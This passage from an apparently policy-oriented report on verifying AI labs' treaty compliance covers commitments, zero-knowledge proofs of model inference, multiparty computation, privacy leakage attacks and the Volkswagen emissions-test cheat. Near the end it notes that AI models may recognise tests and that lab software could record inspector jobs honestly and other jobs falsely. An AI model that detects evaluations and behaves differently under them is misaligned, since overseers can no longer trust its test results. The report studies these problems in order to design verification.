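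```
hash(record 3)     = c95e
hash(c95e, 14b7)   = d416
hash(3b80, d416)   = 5c1a
hash(5c1a, 92fd)   = e07b     (matches the root)
```

If the lab had changed the launcher in record 3, every line would give a different code. Deleting a record or adding one would also change the root. The inspector sees one record and learns almost nothing about the other seven. The method works for large registers too, because doubling the number of records adds only one code to the calculation. For 100,000 records, the lab would supply 17 codes, or 544 bytes.

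The codes can still reveal records that are easy to guess. A job record has only a few fields, so an inspector who received 14b7 could hash likely versions of record 4 until one matched. The usual defense is to hash each record together with a secret random number. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving which AI model wrote a reply, does this and also includes each entry's position in the hash, so that nobody can pass off one entry as another.

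A commitment protects records only from the moment the inspector receives it. A lab that sent a root once a month would have up to a month to edit its register, so labs should send one at least daily. A lab that later finds an honest mistake can add a correction without overwriting the original record.

Some designs give the lab even less time to edit its records. Cankaya would tap the data center's network to capture evidence and commit to it, then later examine random samples of the recordings. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes hardware that produces commitments while it runs the lab's computations. The lab later takes its data to a neutral data center, where the commitments show whether it has brought the originals.

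The lab also has to keep the records, because nobody can reconstruct them from a root. If the lab claims that a disk failure lost the records, the inspector has the root but nothing to compare it with. An agreement could let the inspector presume the worst when records are missing, as French tax law does.

### Mailboxes at nuclear fuel plants

Nuclear inspectors have long used a similar arrangement. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) explain in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* that some plants, such as those making reactor fuel, had been filing "mailbox" declarations with the International Atomic Energy Agency for two decades. Each day, before knowing whether anyone will check, the operator records in a secure computer what the plant received, produced and shipped. The operator then keeps the material on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive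 on random days at short notice, open the mailbox, and check that day's declaration against the material.

Boyer and colleagues worked out how this could apply to a plant that enriches uranium. They wanted at least a 50 percent chance of detecting within a year that the operator had diverted 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. Fewer inspections meant that the plant had to hold its cylinders of uranium for longer:

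| Random inspections per year | Days the plant must hold each cylinder |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

Operators want to ship their product quickly, and the agency wants to make fewer trips. Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 inspections a year would be tolerable for both.

An AI lab would also need a holding period. Inspectors can use a root to check that a job record is unchanged, but to check whether the record was accurate, they need something to compare it with. If the lab keeps the code, the data and some of the checkpoints from each job, inspectors can rerun part of the job and see whether the result matches. Keeping these files takes a lot of storage. One checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model fills at least two terabytes if each parameter takes two bytes.

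These files would be weaker evidence than a cylinder of uranium, because the lab could have made them up. But to fake a job record, the lab would need a fake checkpoint that the declared code could have produced from the declared data, and the easiest way to make one might be to run the declared job.

### Proving an answer without an inspector's computer

Even after the records are fixed, the inspector has to trust the machine that runs the program. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. The lab runs the program on any computer and sends the answer with a proof that the inspector can check on an ordinary computer. The neutron-beam comparison of warheads drew on the same idea, but for digital records the proof is entirely mathematical.

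An honest lab can always produce such a proof if the statement is true, while a lab that tries to prove a false statement has only a negligible chance of success. The inspector learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

Suppose the lab wants to prove that none of today's eight jobs exceeded 10^22 operations. The full statement is that the lab knows eight records which hash up to the root e07b, and that the operations in each are within the limit. A typical proof works like this:

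1. The lab turns the rule into arithmetic. In units of 10^20 operations, the limit is 100. A job of 35 units leaves a margin of 65.
2. It shows that the margin is not negative by writing it as seven binary digits, in this case 1000001. Each digit *b* has to satisfy *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. A job of 350 units would leave a margin of −250, and no set of seven binary digits adds up to that.
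3. It adds equations that hash the eight records and combine the hashes up to e07b. Without these, it could prove the rule for eight records it had just invented.
4. It encodes all the hidden values as polynomials, which are formulas like 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2, and commits to them. If every equation holds, certain polynomials are identical. If even one fails, they differ.
5. The polynomials are compared at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so with 10^37 points to choose from, a random one almost certainly exposes a false statement.
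6. The lab gets the random point by hashing its own commitment, so it cannot pick a convenient one and the inspector doesn't have to be online. It also mixes random numbers into the polynomials, so that the values at that point reveal nothing about the records.

A mistake in the equations could let a lab cheat. Proof systems usually replace each number with its remainder after division by a large prime. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses the prime 2,130,706,433. Solberg warns that an equation can hold for the remainders but be false for the numbers themselves. For example, a cluster of 1,000 chips supplies 2,592,000,000 chip-seconds in a 30-day month. That is larger than the prime, so a program that doesn't guard against this would record the remainder, 461,293,567, making a full month's work look like about five days'. Sable prevents this by proving limits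 on the size of every intermediate value.

Proving the answer to a counting question should take little compute. Most of the work is proving the hashes, and Solberg measured 2.8 millionths of a second for each basic step of a common hash function on one graphics chip. A tree over 100,000 short records needs roughly 300,000 steps, which would take about a second. This estimate excludes the time to commit to the intermediate values, which Solberg had not yet measured. Even if that made the total a hundred times longer, the lab would finish in minutes.

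### Proofs about code and AI models

In 2021 Zhiyong Fang and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to program analysis, proving facts about how a program would behave without revealing its source code. A proof for a 2,000-line program took roughly half an hour. This kind of analysis is better suited to checking exact properties, such as whether a program can ever reach a certain instruction, than to judging whether its training method is new.

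In 2024 Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues combined proofs with commitments in a design very close to what a lab inspection needs. A company commits to its training data and its finished model, and proves that training on that data produced that model. An auditor can then ask about either, such as whether the data included a certain copyrighted image, and the company returns the answer with a proof. The method hides the data and the model's weights but reveals its architecture. The team tested it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than a modern language model.

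Proofs about language models have since become much faster. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed more than half a day for a proof about the same model. The table also includes zkLLM, an academic system from 2024, whose proving time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

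| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so its computation is easier to prove than its size suggests. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve still took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Each proof of a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Sable's overhead was 41 to 50 times, and Solberg puts the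 cost of the 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

An inspection could use such a system to prove an AI reviewer's verdicts. The lab would run the agreed reviewing model on its committed code and prove that this model had answered "pass". In the earlier example, a reviewer read 1,000 tokens of changed code for each of 100,000 jobs. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove all of these reviews in about eleven days, and the inspector could check the proofs in about a day on a 24-thread processor. At Sable's price, proving the reviews would cost about $1,600, less than the $5,800 it would have cost just to run a much smaller model in the Cambridge enclave prototype.

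FlashProve and Sable would both need changes before they could be used in an inspection, because they are designed for a customer who knows the question and wants to know which model answered it. In an inspection, the model could be public, but the question would include the lab's code, which would have to stay hidden. FlashProve hides the model's weights but not the question. Sable hides neither completely, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Hiding the question should be possible, since Song's design already hides any secret instructions a company adds to a customer's question.

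FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a rule, its definitions and a long file of code. By default it proves only the next token, which would be enough for a one-word verdict, but not if the reviewer has to reason at length before reaching it.

Because chips round decimal numbers differently, FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, which sometimes gives a different answer from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. This limitation matters less for a reviewer than for the lab's own models, since the two sides could adopt the whole-number version as the official reviewer and test its accuracy beforehand. But the lab's past training jobs used decimal numbers, so a proof about a whole-number copy would not show what those jobs did.

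Song tries to prove the original calculation by checking random pieces of it and allowing for rounding errors. This makes proofs practical for unmodified models, but it would miss small violations. At the default setting, a company could get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The design comes from an independent researcher's preprint, and its main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

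*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also relies on partial checks. Committing to every intermediate value in a run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, tens of thousands of times faster than zkLLM's full proof. The lab would then show the inspector only the values along certain paths through the model and the weights that produced them, so the method saves time by giving up some secrecy.

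Proving that a lab trained a model as it claimed is harder, because training repeats the calculation over trillions of tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) timed proofs for a single 512-token challenge. The proofs took from 16 seconds for the smallest model to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters, and committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters. At such speeds, proving every step of a large run would take far too long. A lab could instead commit to its checkpoints and prove a few steps that the inspector picks at random. This would probably reveal a run that was false throughout, but it could miss a brief departure from the declared method.

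Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that could replace the three computers that check each other, if the proofs mature enough. For counting questions, the proofs may already be the better choice, since the inspector does not need to trust any chip in the lab, only the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol is sound. But according to Help Net Security, the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

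### When the question is secret too

The lab has to know the question to prove an answer, but the inspector sometimes has reason to hide it. For example, if an informant gave the inspectorate the fingerprint of a forbidden model, asking about that model by name could expose the informant. A test may also be too dangerous to reveal, as a real version of the 2024 biology test would have been.

Secure multiparty computation lets two or more parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other what they put in. Each party splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares and spreads them across the parties' machines. In this example, the lab splits the sizes of two jobs, and both machines keep only the last two digits of any total:

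| | Share on the lab's machine | Share on the inspector's machine | Shares combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A: 35 units | 80 | 55 | 135, so 35 |
| Job B: 20 units | 47 | 73 | 120, so 20 |
| Sum of the shares | 27 | 28 | 55 |

The inspector's machine holds the shares 55 and 73, which could belong to jobs of any size. Each machine adds its own shares, and the two jobs' total of 55 units is revealed only when the machines combine their results. The inspector can split a secret question in the same way. A search for the informant's model would compare the secret fingerprint with every fingerprint in the lab's register and reveal only whether one matched.

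Each machine can add hidden numbers on its own. To multiply or compare them, the machines have to exchange messages, and a long program requires an enormous number of messages. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that this communication is a large part of the method's overhead. Researchers have run language models this way, but the method is better suited to short searches and sums. In 2015, for instance, Estonian researchers used it to link about ten million tax records with education records to see whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time.

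Unlike the Estonian agencies, which had no reason to falsify their data, a lab might put false numbers into its shares. The joint calculation would therefore also have to recompute the hash tree and compare its root with the one the inspector holds, which could take far longer than the search itself. The lab would need protection too, since it could not see the question it was answering. The calculation could first check that the hidden question has an agreed form, such as a search for one fingerprint, and reject any other.

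If the question is not secret, a zero-knowledge proof is simpler, because the lab can do all the work on its own machines. If both sides trust the chip, an enclave can hide both the data and the question with much less overhead, as Google's 2026 pilot did. Multiparty computation is therefore most useful when both the records and the question are secret, the calculation is short, and the two sides have no machine they both trust.

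### Unchanged records can still be false

A commitment shows that the lab has not changed its records since the inspector received the root, but the records may have been false from the start. If the lab's software writes "employee" whenever an agent launches a large job, the tree will preserve that false entry, and a zero-knowledge proof would then show that the records comply with the rule.

Even so, the commitment makes lying riskier. The lab has to choose its story on the day, before it knows what the inspector will ask or what other evidence will turn up, and it can't change it later. If an employee reports the job a year afterwards, the inspector can open that day's record and compare it with the employee's account.

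The agreement can also require the records to refer to each other. Each job's record could include the hash of the code the job ran and, if an agent launched the job, the hash of the agent's transcript. A program could then check that every hash matches a file in the committed repository or transcript store. To relabel one job, a lab would have to invent a consistent set of files to support the new label.

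None of this would reveal a second cluster with its own register, or a second repository that the lab never mentioned. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem. A plant could account correctly for all its declared uranium while enriching more that it had never declared. According to Boyer and colleagues, the inspection system agreed in 1983 did not address this, and by 2006 inspectors were visiting some enrichment plants about 20 times a year with no way to detect it.

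Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras and random visits to catch undeclared cylinders while they were connected to the machinery. In their example, a plant using a fifth of its capacity for secret production would need about 19 days to make a significant amount, so 13 random visits a year would have an even chance of catching the secret production. AI experiments are much shorter. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in under three hours, so 13 visits would have about a 0.4 percent chance of coinciding with a single secret run.

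Harack and colleagues explain that a state can easily show what a declared team or facility does, but has great trouble showing that no other team exists. They too would use compute accounting to limit how much secret work is possible. Baker and colleagues also separate the search for undeclared computing from checks on declared work, and divide the search into accounting for all the chips in known data centers and looking for hidden ones.

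Chip counts and power meters could help with the known data centers. For hidden ones, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips.

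## What the answers give away

Commitments and proofs can keep the records hidden, but an inspection still has to reveal an answer to the inspector. If an agreement limits the size of training runs, the inspector is entitled to learn whether a lab stayed below the limit, but any information about how far below is leakage.

### Measuring leakage in bits

One measure of leakage is the number of cases that the answers let an inspector tell apart. A yes-or-no answer separates two cases, and *k* answers separate at most 2^k, so each answer carries at most one bit of information. It often carries much less, because an answer that the inspector expected adds little. If the inspector was already 99 percent sure that the lab would pass, the answer carries about 0.08 bits on average.

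A few bits can still measure a secret precisely if the inspector chooses each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose the inspector knows only that a lab's largest run before the agreement used between 10^22 and 10^27 operations. The true figure is 4 × 10^25, which the lab considers a trade secret. The inspector starts halfway along the range, measured in powers of ten, and keeps halving what is left:

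| Question | Did the run exceed... | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 × 10^24 | Yes | 3.16 × 10^24 to 10^27 |
| 2 | 5.62 × 10^25 | No | 3.16 × 10^24 to 5.62 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.33 × 10^25 | Yes | 1.33 × 10^25 to 5.62 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 2.74 × 10^25 | Yes | 2.74 × 10^25 to 5.62 × 10^25 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 10 | 3.97 × 10^25 | Yes | 3.97 × 10^25 to 4.01 × 10^25 |

Ten yes-or-no answers divide the range into 1,024 slices, and the top of each slice is only about 1 percent above the bottom. Yet each question looks like an ordinary compliance question with a slightly different limit.

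The two sides could prevent most of this by fixing the ten thresholds in advance. A run that exceeds one threshold also exceeds every lower one, so the answers can separate only 11 cases. If the thresholds were spaced evenly on the same scale, the answers would show the run's size only to within a factor of about 2.8.

### When one bit is the secret

Some one-bit answers reveal far more than others. The answer to "Does the code use method X?" may be the whole secret. Before the residual connection became public in 2015, a rival who already suspected it might help would have learned a great deal from a "yes", and an expert could have worked out the rest. Even a "no" could be useful, because it might mean the lab had tried the idea and dropped it.

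The limit of one bit per answer is an average over the possible answers, so a single answer can reveal more. If an inspector has 1,000 equally likely candidates and guesses right the first time, that one answer identifies the correct candidate, which would normally take ten answers.

Baker and colleagues say a compliance test should ideally output only yes or no. They warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm, whereas a large model's weights or a full training dataset might take terabytes. Separate yes-or-no verdicts on a month's 100,000 jobs would total 12.5 kilobytes, which is a reason to report a single verdict for the month instead.

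A one-line method could leak through even less output. If a lab answers 20 yes-or-no questions a month, the inspector has 240 bits, or 30 bytes, after a year. That is enough to hold the line `output = input + layer(input)`, which is 29 characters long at one byte each. Honest answers to fixed questions would not spell out a line of code, but a program with a hidden channel could encode one in its answers. So a limit on the size of the output protects the lab's methods only if someone also checks what each answer depends on.

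Leakage also depends on what the inspector already knows. Dwork and Naor (2010), arguing for a stricter definition of privacy in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, consider what outside information an adversary might have, such as newspapers or labor statistics. If a newspaper has reported that a lab's new model took three times as much computing as its previous one, an answer about how much computing the old model took also reveals something about the new one.

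### Combining harmless answers

Two answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when someone subtracts one from the other. Suppose a lab reports these totals for March:

| Question | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| How much did all projects use? | 690,000 |
| How much did all projects use, apart from the robotics project? | 648,000 |
| Difference: the robotics project | 42,000 |

Subtracting one total from another can reveal the exact size of a single project, even when each total covers dozens. This is called differencing, and the inspector can do it without naming the project. If a total rises by 24,000 chip-hours between Monday and Tuesday and only one job finished in that time, that job used 24,000 chip-hours.

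A database can reveal one person's record even if it refuses questions about very small groups and about groups so large that they leave out only a few records. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows this with an invented college department of 12 people, in which Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The database refuses any question about fewer than two people or more than ten, so nobody can ask for Dodd's salary directly. But it will give the total salary of all five women, $90,000, and of the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

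That attack needs a new pair of groups for each person. Denning and colleagues also found what they called a general tracker, a single group that can be used to answer any refused question. In the example, the group is all the men:

| Group | Total salaries |
|---|---|
| Men | $104,000 |
| Women | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | $90,000 |

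The first two totals add up to $194,000, which counts everyone once. The last two add up to $209,000, which counts Dodd twice and everyone else once. The difference, $15,000, is again her salary. The same method would work for anyone else in the department.

Raising the minimum group size does not help until the lab refuses so many questions that the database is nearly useless. A general tracker can exist as long as the smallest permitted group is no more than a quarter of the database, and a pair of trackers used together can work up to a third. For a register of 100,000 jobs, the lab would have to refuse every question covering fewer than about 33,000 jobs or more than about 67,000, and some projects might still be exposed. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues concluded that "compromise is straightforward and cheap", and cited a calculation by Jan Schlörer that, under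 simple assumptions, often more than 99 percent of possible groups would serve as a tracker.

An attacker who asks enough questions can recover a whole database instead of one record. Suppose the secret is which of four jobs an AI agent launched, and the lab will only say how many agent-launched jobs there are in a group of three:

| Jobs in the group | Launched by an agent |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1 |
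| 1, 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |

The three answers are about groups of jobs, but together they reveal all four records. The answers add up to 4, and that sum counts jobs 1, 2 and 3 twice each and job 4 three times. If an agent had launched job 4, the sum would be odd, so a person must have launched it. The second answer then shows that agents launched jobs 1 and 3, and the first answer shows that a person launched job 2.

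In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a similar attack works on large databases even if every answer is slightly wrong. The attacker asks about many groups, which can be chosen at random, then looks for a set of records that would have produced roughly those answers. Any such set must match the real one almost everywhere. To stop the attack, the errors must be at least about the square root of the number of records, or about 316 for 100,000 jobs. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's summary of such results: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

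### What the defenses cost

The attacks all rely on the freedom to choose groups. Denning and colleagues found that a database cannot keep every record secret and also give exact totals for arbitrary groups. A treaty inspector seldom needs arbitrary groups, so the most useful defense is a fixed list of questions. Before the inspection, the two sides can check whether any combination of the permitted totals isolates a single project, and remove a question if one does. However, an inspector who finds something unexpected cannot pursue it without negotiating a new question.

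A related idea in *The Tracker* is to sort the records into blocks and let each question cover only whole blocks. If a lab put its projects into blocks of ten, an inspector could use clever questions to isolate a block but never a project within it. However, an inspector who found too much computing in one block could not tell which project was responsible.

A cap on the number of questions limits leakage even if nobody has foreseen a dangerous combination. The cap has to cover all inspectors together, since the draft agreement gives both governments everything the international body receives. It also has to count follow-up questions. But the inspector could then run out of questions halfway through an investigation, and a host with something to hide could make that happen sooner by giving unclear explanations.

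Coarser answers can still reveal confidential information, and they can hide violations. If the lab rounds both March totals to the nearest 10,000 chip-hours, they become 690,000 and 650,000, and the robotics project still appears to have used about 40,000. The rounding could also hide a run of 2,800 chip-hours, which is enough to reach the draft's supervision threshold. Answering from a random sample of jobs would blur the totals too, but the sample would probably miss a single violation.

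Privacy researchers often prefer to add random noise to each answer. Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* already recommended this kind of technique, because "seemingly innocuous statistics" contain traces of the data behind them. Noise that is too weak won't prevent someone from reconstructing the data, so someone has to work out how much is enough.

### Differential privacy

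Reconstruction attacks led researchers to a precise definition of enough noise, called differential privacy. The intuition, in Microsoft's *Database Privacy*, is that the system should behave in essentially the same way whether or not the database includes any one individual. Formally, let *M* be the program that answers the question, and let *D* and *D′* be any two databases that differ in one record. The program is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*:

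```
Pr[M(D) is in S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]
```

Here Pr means probability, *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a record can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. An observer of the result therefore learns very little about whether the record was included. Epsilon also works as a budget because its values add up across questions, so ten questions at 0.1 each use 1.0.

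Adding noise works well for totals over many records. Suppose agents launched 31,240 of a lab's 100,000 jobs. Adding or removing one job changes that count by at most one, so at ε = 0.1 the standard method shifts it by about 10 in either direction. The lab might report 31,252, which is accurate enough to show how quickly it is automating its research.

Noise makes an answer about a single record useless. *Differential Privacy under Fire* (Haeberlen, 2011) illustrates this in slides on film ratings. A count of viewers comes back as 826,392, accurate to within 100, while a question about one viewer, Bob, returns 18, give or take 700, which reveals nothing about him.

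A compliance verdict is usually an answer of that second kind. Suppose two registers are identical except that one contains a single forbidden job. The inspector needs the program to report "pass" for one and "violation" for the other, but differential privacy requires it to treat them almost alike. If the program is right with probability *p* in both cases, the formula allows *p* to be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε):

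| ε | Highest chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5 percent |
| 1 | 73 percent |
| 4.6 | 99 percent |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the verdict is barely more accurate than a coin toss. At 4.6, the inspector gets a fairly reliable verdict, but a single record can make a result 99 times as likely, so the record has little privacy.

Differential privacy also works poorly for totals of computing work, because jobs vary so much in size. To hide a job that used 1,000 chips for a day, the noise has to cover 24,000 chip-hours. At ε = 1, the typical error would also be 24,000 chip-hours, more than eight times the 2,800 that a secret run at the supervision threshold would need. A lab usually wants to protect a whole project, which may consist of thousands of jobs and would need even more noise. Differential privacy would therefore be useful for statistics about the industry, such as the share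 of jobs that agents launch, but a lab has to protect its verdicts in some other way.

### Leaks outside the answer

The formula covers only the result that the program is designed to release. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011), in the paper behind those slides, attacked PINQ and Airavat, two systems that were supposed to guarantee differential privacy. In one attack, a specially written question returned a properly noisy answer but also revealed, through another channel, whether Bob watched pornography. All their attacks were feasible in PINQ, and some were feasible in Airavat.

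Error messages can leak in the same way. An inspector could write this innocent-looking count:

```
for each job:
    if project is "robotics" and 1 / (chips - 1000) > 0:
        add one to the count
```

Databases save time by skipping the second test when the first one fails. So the database does the division only for robotics jobs, and if one of them used exactly 1,000 chips, it divides by zero and stops with an error. Adding noise to the count does not hide that error. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* uses the errors and differences in running time that such shortcuts cause to attack a differential privacy system that Uber had released. The attack recovered millions of values perfectly, even with ε below 1.0.

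Generating the noise can leak information about the answer. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) points out that a program may take longer to produce some random numbers than others. An observer who times the program could estimate the noise and subtract it. The way computers round decimal numbers can also reveal the answer despite the noise.

The defense is to make every run look the same from outside. The program could release its answer at an agreed hour, however early it finished, and report "unknown" after any error, with the details going only to the lab. Haeberlen and colleagues built a defense that worked against the channels a remote attacker could use, but it made questions take longer to answer. A treaty inspector could easily wait a day. Reporting "unknown" is more of a problem, because a lab could avoid a real answer by storing records that crash the program.

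The program's requests for more data can also reveal information. Suppose the program adds up job records and requests an agent's transcript only when it cannot clear a job. An inspector who saw the request would learn that the job was large or unusual. The program could avoid this by always reading all the transcripts, or by sending its requests only to the lab's own storage system.

Far more information may leave the lab when it explains a flag. In the earlier example, a good check flagged 500 permitted jobs. If the lab explained each one in 500 characters, the inspector would receive 250,000 characters, about as much text as a short novel. A reviewer looking for new training methods is most likely to wrongly flag code that resembles one, so the lab would be explaining its most original work. An inspector who wanted to learn the lab's secrets would therefore have a reason to prefer a tool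 that raised many false flags.

If a finding stays ambiguous and people have to read the records, Baker and colleagues would start with the lab's most relevant employees, who may already know the material. Inspectors would read the code themselves only as a last resort, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this would breach confidentiality.

Human inspectors remember what they read. Baker and colleagues note that AI auditors would have an advantage because their memory can be wiped afterwards. An AI auditor could also design new tests in response to what it found, which a fixed program can't do. But it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough, and wiping the auditor's memory does not erase the answers it has already sent. The inspectorate will keep those answers and can combine them with the next year's answers.

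### What a question reveals about the inspector

The host can also learn from a question what the inspector suspects or knows. If the inspector asks whether agent-07 trained a model on the robotics cluster between March 2 and March 4, the host can infer that someone has probably talked, whereas it would learn nothing from being asked whether any agent exceeded the limit last year.

Baker and colleagues counted 222 core contributors named in the paper on Meta's Llama 3. If a team of that size had an informant and only four people knew what happened in those three days, the question would narrow the search for the informant from 222 people to four, which is almost six bits of information. Two more bits would identify the informant.

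Baker and colleagues consider a similar danger in interviews. If inspectors talk longer with employees who report violations, the lab can work out who they are, so Baker and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal time. An inspectorate could likewise put a narrow question to every lab, or hide it among questions about other days and clusters. But each extra question reveals information about a lab that may have done nothing wrong, and counts toward any cap.

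Questions can also expose the limits of the inspector's knowledge. If the inspector asks in detail about three of a lab's clusters and never mentions the fourth, the lab may conclude that the inspector doesn't know about it. A threshold in a question can reveal the smallest run the inspector expects to detect, and therefore how large a secret run could be without much risk of being caught.

An inspector can hide part of a question from the lab. In the 2024 rehearsal, according to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could read the British institute's test code but not its questions. An inspector could show the lab a program that searches for jobs on a certain date and keep the date secret. The lab would know what kind of answer the program could send out, but not what had prompted the search. If the answer led to a visit the next day, though, the lab could probably guess what the inspector had been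 looking for.

### The most exposed secrets

Labs would want to protect their methods, the scale of their runs, their schedules and their staffing. The following ranking is a judgment based on the examples above, not a measurement:

| Rank | Secret | Questions that expose it | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Methods | Does the code use a named technique? Why did the software flag this job? | One, if the guess is right |
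| 2 | Scale of runs | Did the run exceed this threshold? What is the total without this project? | Ten thresholds or two totals |
| 3 | Schedules | Had the run started by this date? | Nine, to find a day within a year |
| 4 | Staffing | Did more than this many people launch jobs for the project? | Nine, for a team of up to 500 |

Methods rank first because a single answer can reveal one and a rival can use it immediately. Baker and colleagues give some support for this placement. They consider records of how a lab uses its chips highly sensitive because those records contain its model weights and algorithms. They consider records of which chips the lab owns less sensitive.

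The scale of a run is easy to extract but less valuable, since a lab that learns a rival used 4 × 10^25 operations does not learn how to use them well. Even a single approved question can reveal a lab's training schedule if the inspector repeats it. A lab that reported every day whether it was training above a threshold would reveal when each large run began and ended. Those dates matter a great deal before a model's release but very little afterwards.

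Staffing comes last partly because labs already publish some staffing information. Baker and colleagues count 85 core contributors named in the GPT-4 paper, 222 in the Llama 3 paper and 712 in the Gemini paper, though each company defines the term differently. The size of a team working on an unannounced project would be more sensitive.

If this order is right, an agreement should put the strictest limits on questions that name a technique and on what the lab must explain after a flag. It could allow fixed counting questions more freely, but with only one answer covering each month, to hide the dates of individual runs.

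## Should the lab know the questions in advance?

A lab that knows which question is coming can prepare for it, honestly or otherwise. A disclosed query is a question whose exact content the host knows before its records are fixed. With a secret query, the host learns the content later or not at all. Each kind looks unacceptable to one side:

1. A host that knows the exact check can arrange its conduct or its records to pass.
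2. A host that has not read the program cannot certify that it is harmless.
3. So if the host reads the program, the inspector should distrust the answer, and if it does not, it should refuse to run the program.

The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that the host can read the program only while it can still change its records. Without that assumption, both premises can be true and the two sides can still agree on a query.

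### A car that recognized its test

American regulators measure a new car's emissions in a laboratory, with its wheels turning on rollers. The main test takes about 31 minutes of driving, and federal regulations specify the car's speed for every second. A carmaker therefore knows exactly how the car will be driven, as well as the legal limit on its emissions.

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche used this knowledge to cheat. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, published by the US Environmental Protection Agency, they gave certain diesel cars software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only while it lasted. In its formal notice to the company, the agency listed the signals that the software used, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, a car speeds up and slows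 down in a known pattern while nobody steers. In simplified form, the software did this:

```
if the steering wheel stays still
   and the speed follows the test pattern:
       run the emissions controls fully
otherwise:
       run them at reduced strength
```

In normal driving, the Volkswagen and Audi diesels emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The first allegations covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reports that there were about 482,000 of these cars.

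The official test could not expose the software, because the cars passed it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery to researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on roads. In their 2014 report, two Volkswagens that had passed on rollers exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit on the road, a Jetta by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit.

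Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. The regulators then refused to approve the next year's models until the company explained the excess pollution, and in September it admitted what the software did. That month EPA told carmakers that it was adding tests to find such software, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported. An EPA official, Christopher Grundler, told reporters that the carmakers did not need to know what the tests were.

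Volkswagen had to know the emissions limit to meet it deliberately. The cheating worked because the company also knew the driving pattern used in the test, and its cars could detect when that pattern had begun. EPA's new tests kept the limit public but the driving pattern secret.

AI models may also recognize tests. Scher notes that evaluators lack methods that hold up against increasingly test-aware models, so a model's test results can only suggest that something needs investigating. A search of job records has an advantage because it covers months of ordinary work, much as the road measurements covered ordinary driving. But the researchers who made those measurements brought their own instruments, whereas a lab's own software writes its job records. That software could record an inspector's test jobs correctly and other jobs incorrectly.

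### Officials whom Uber recognized

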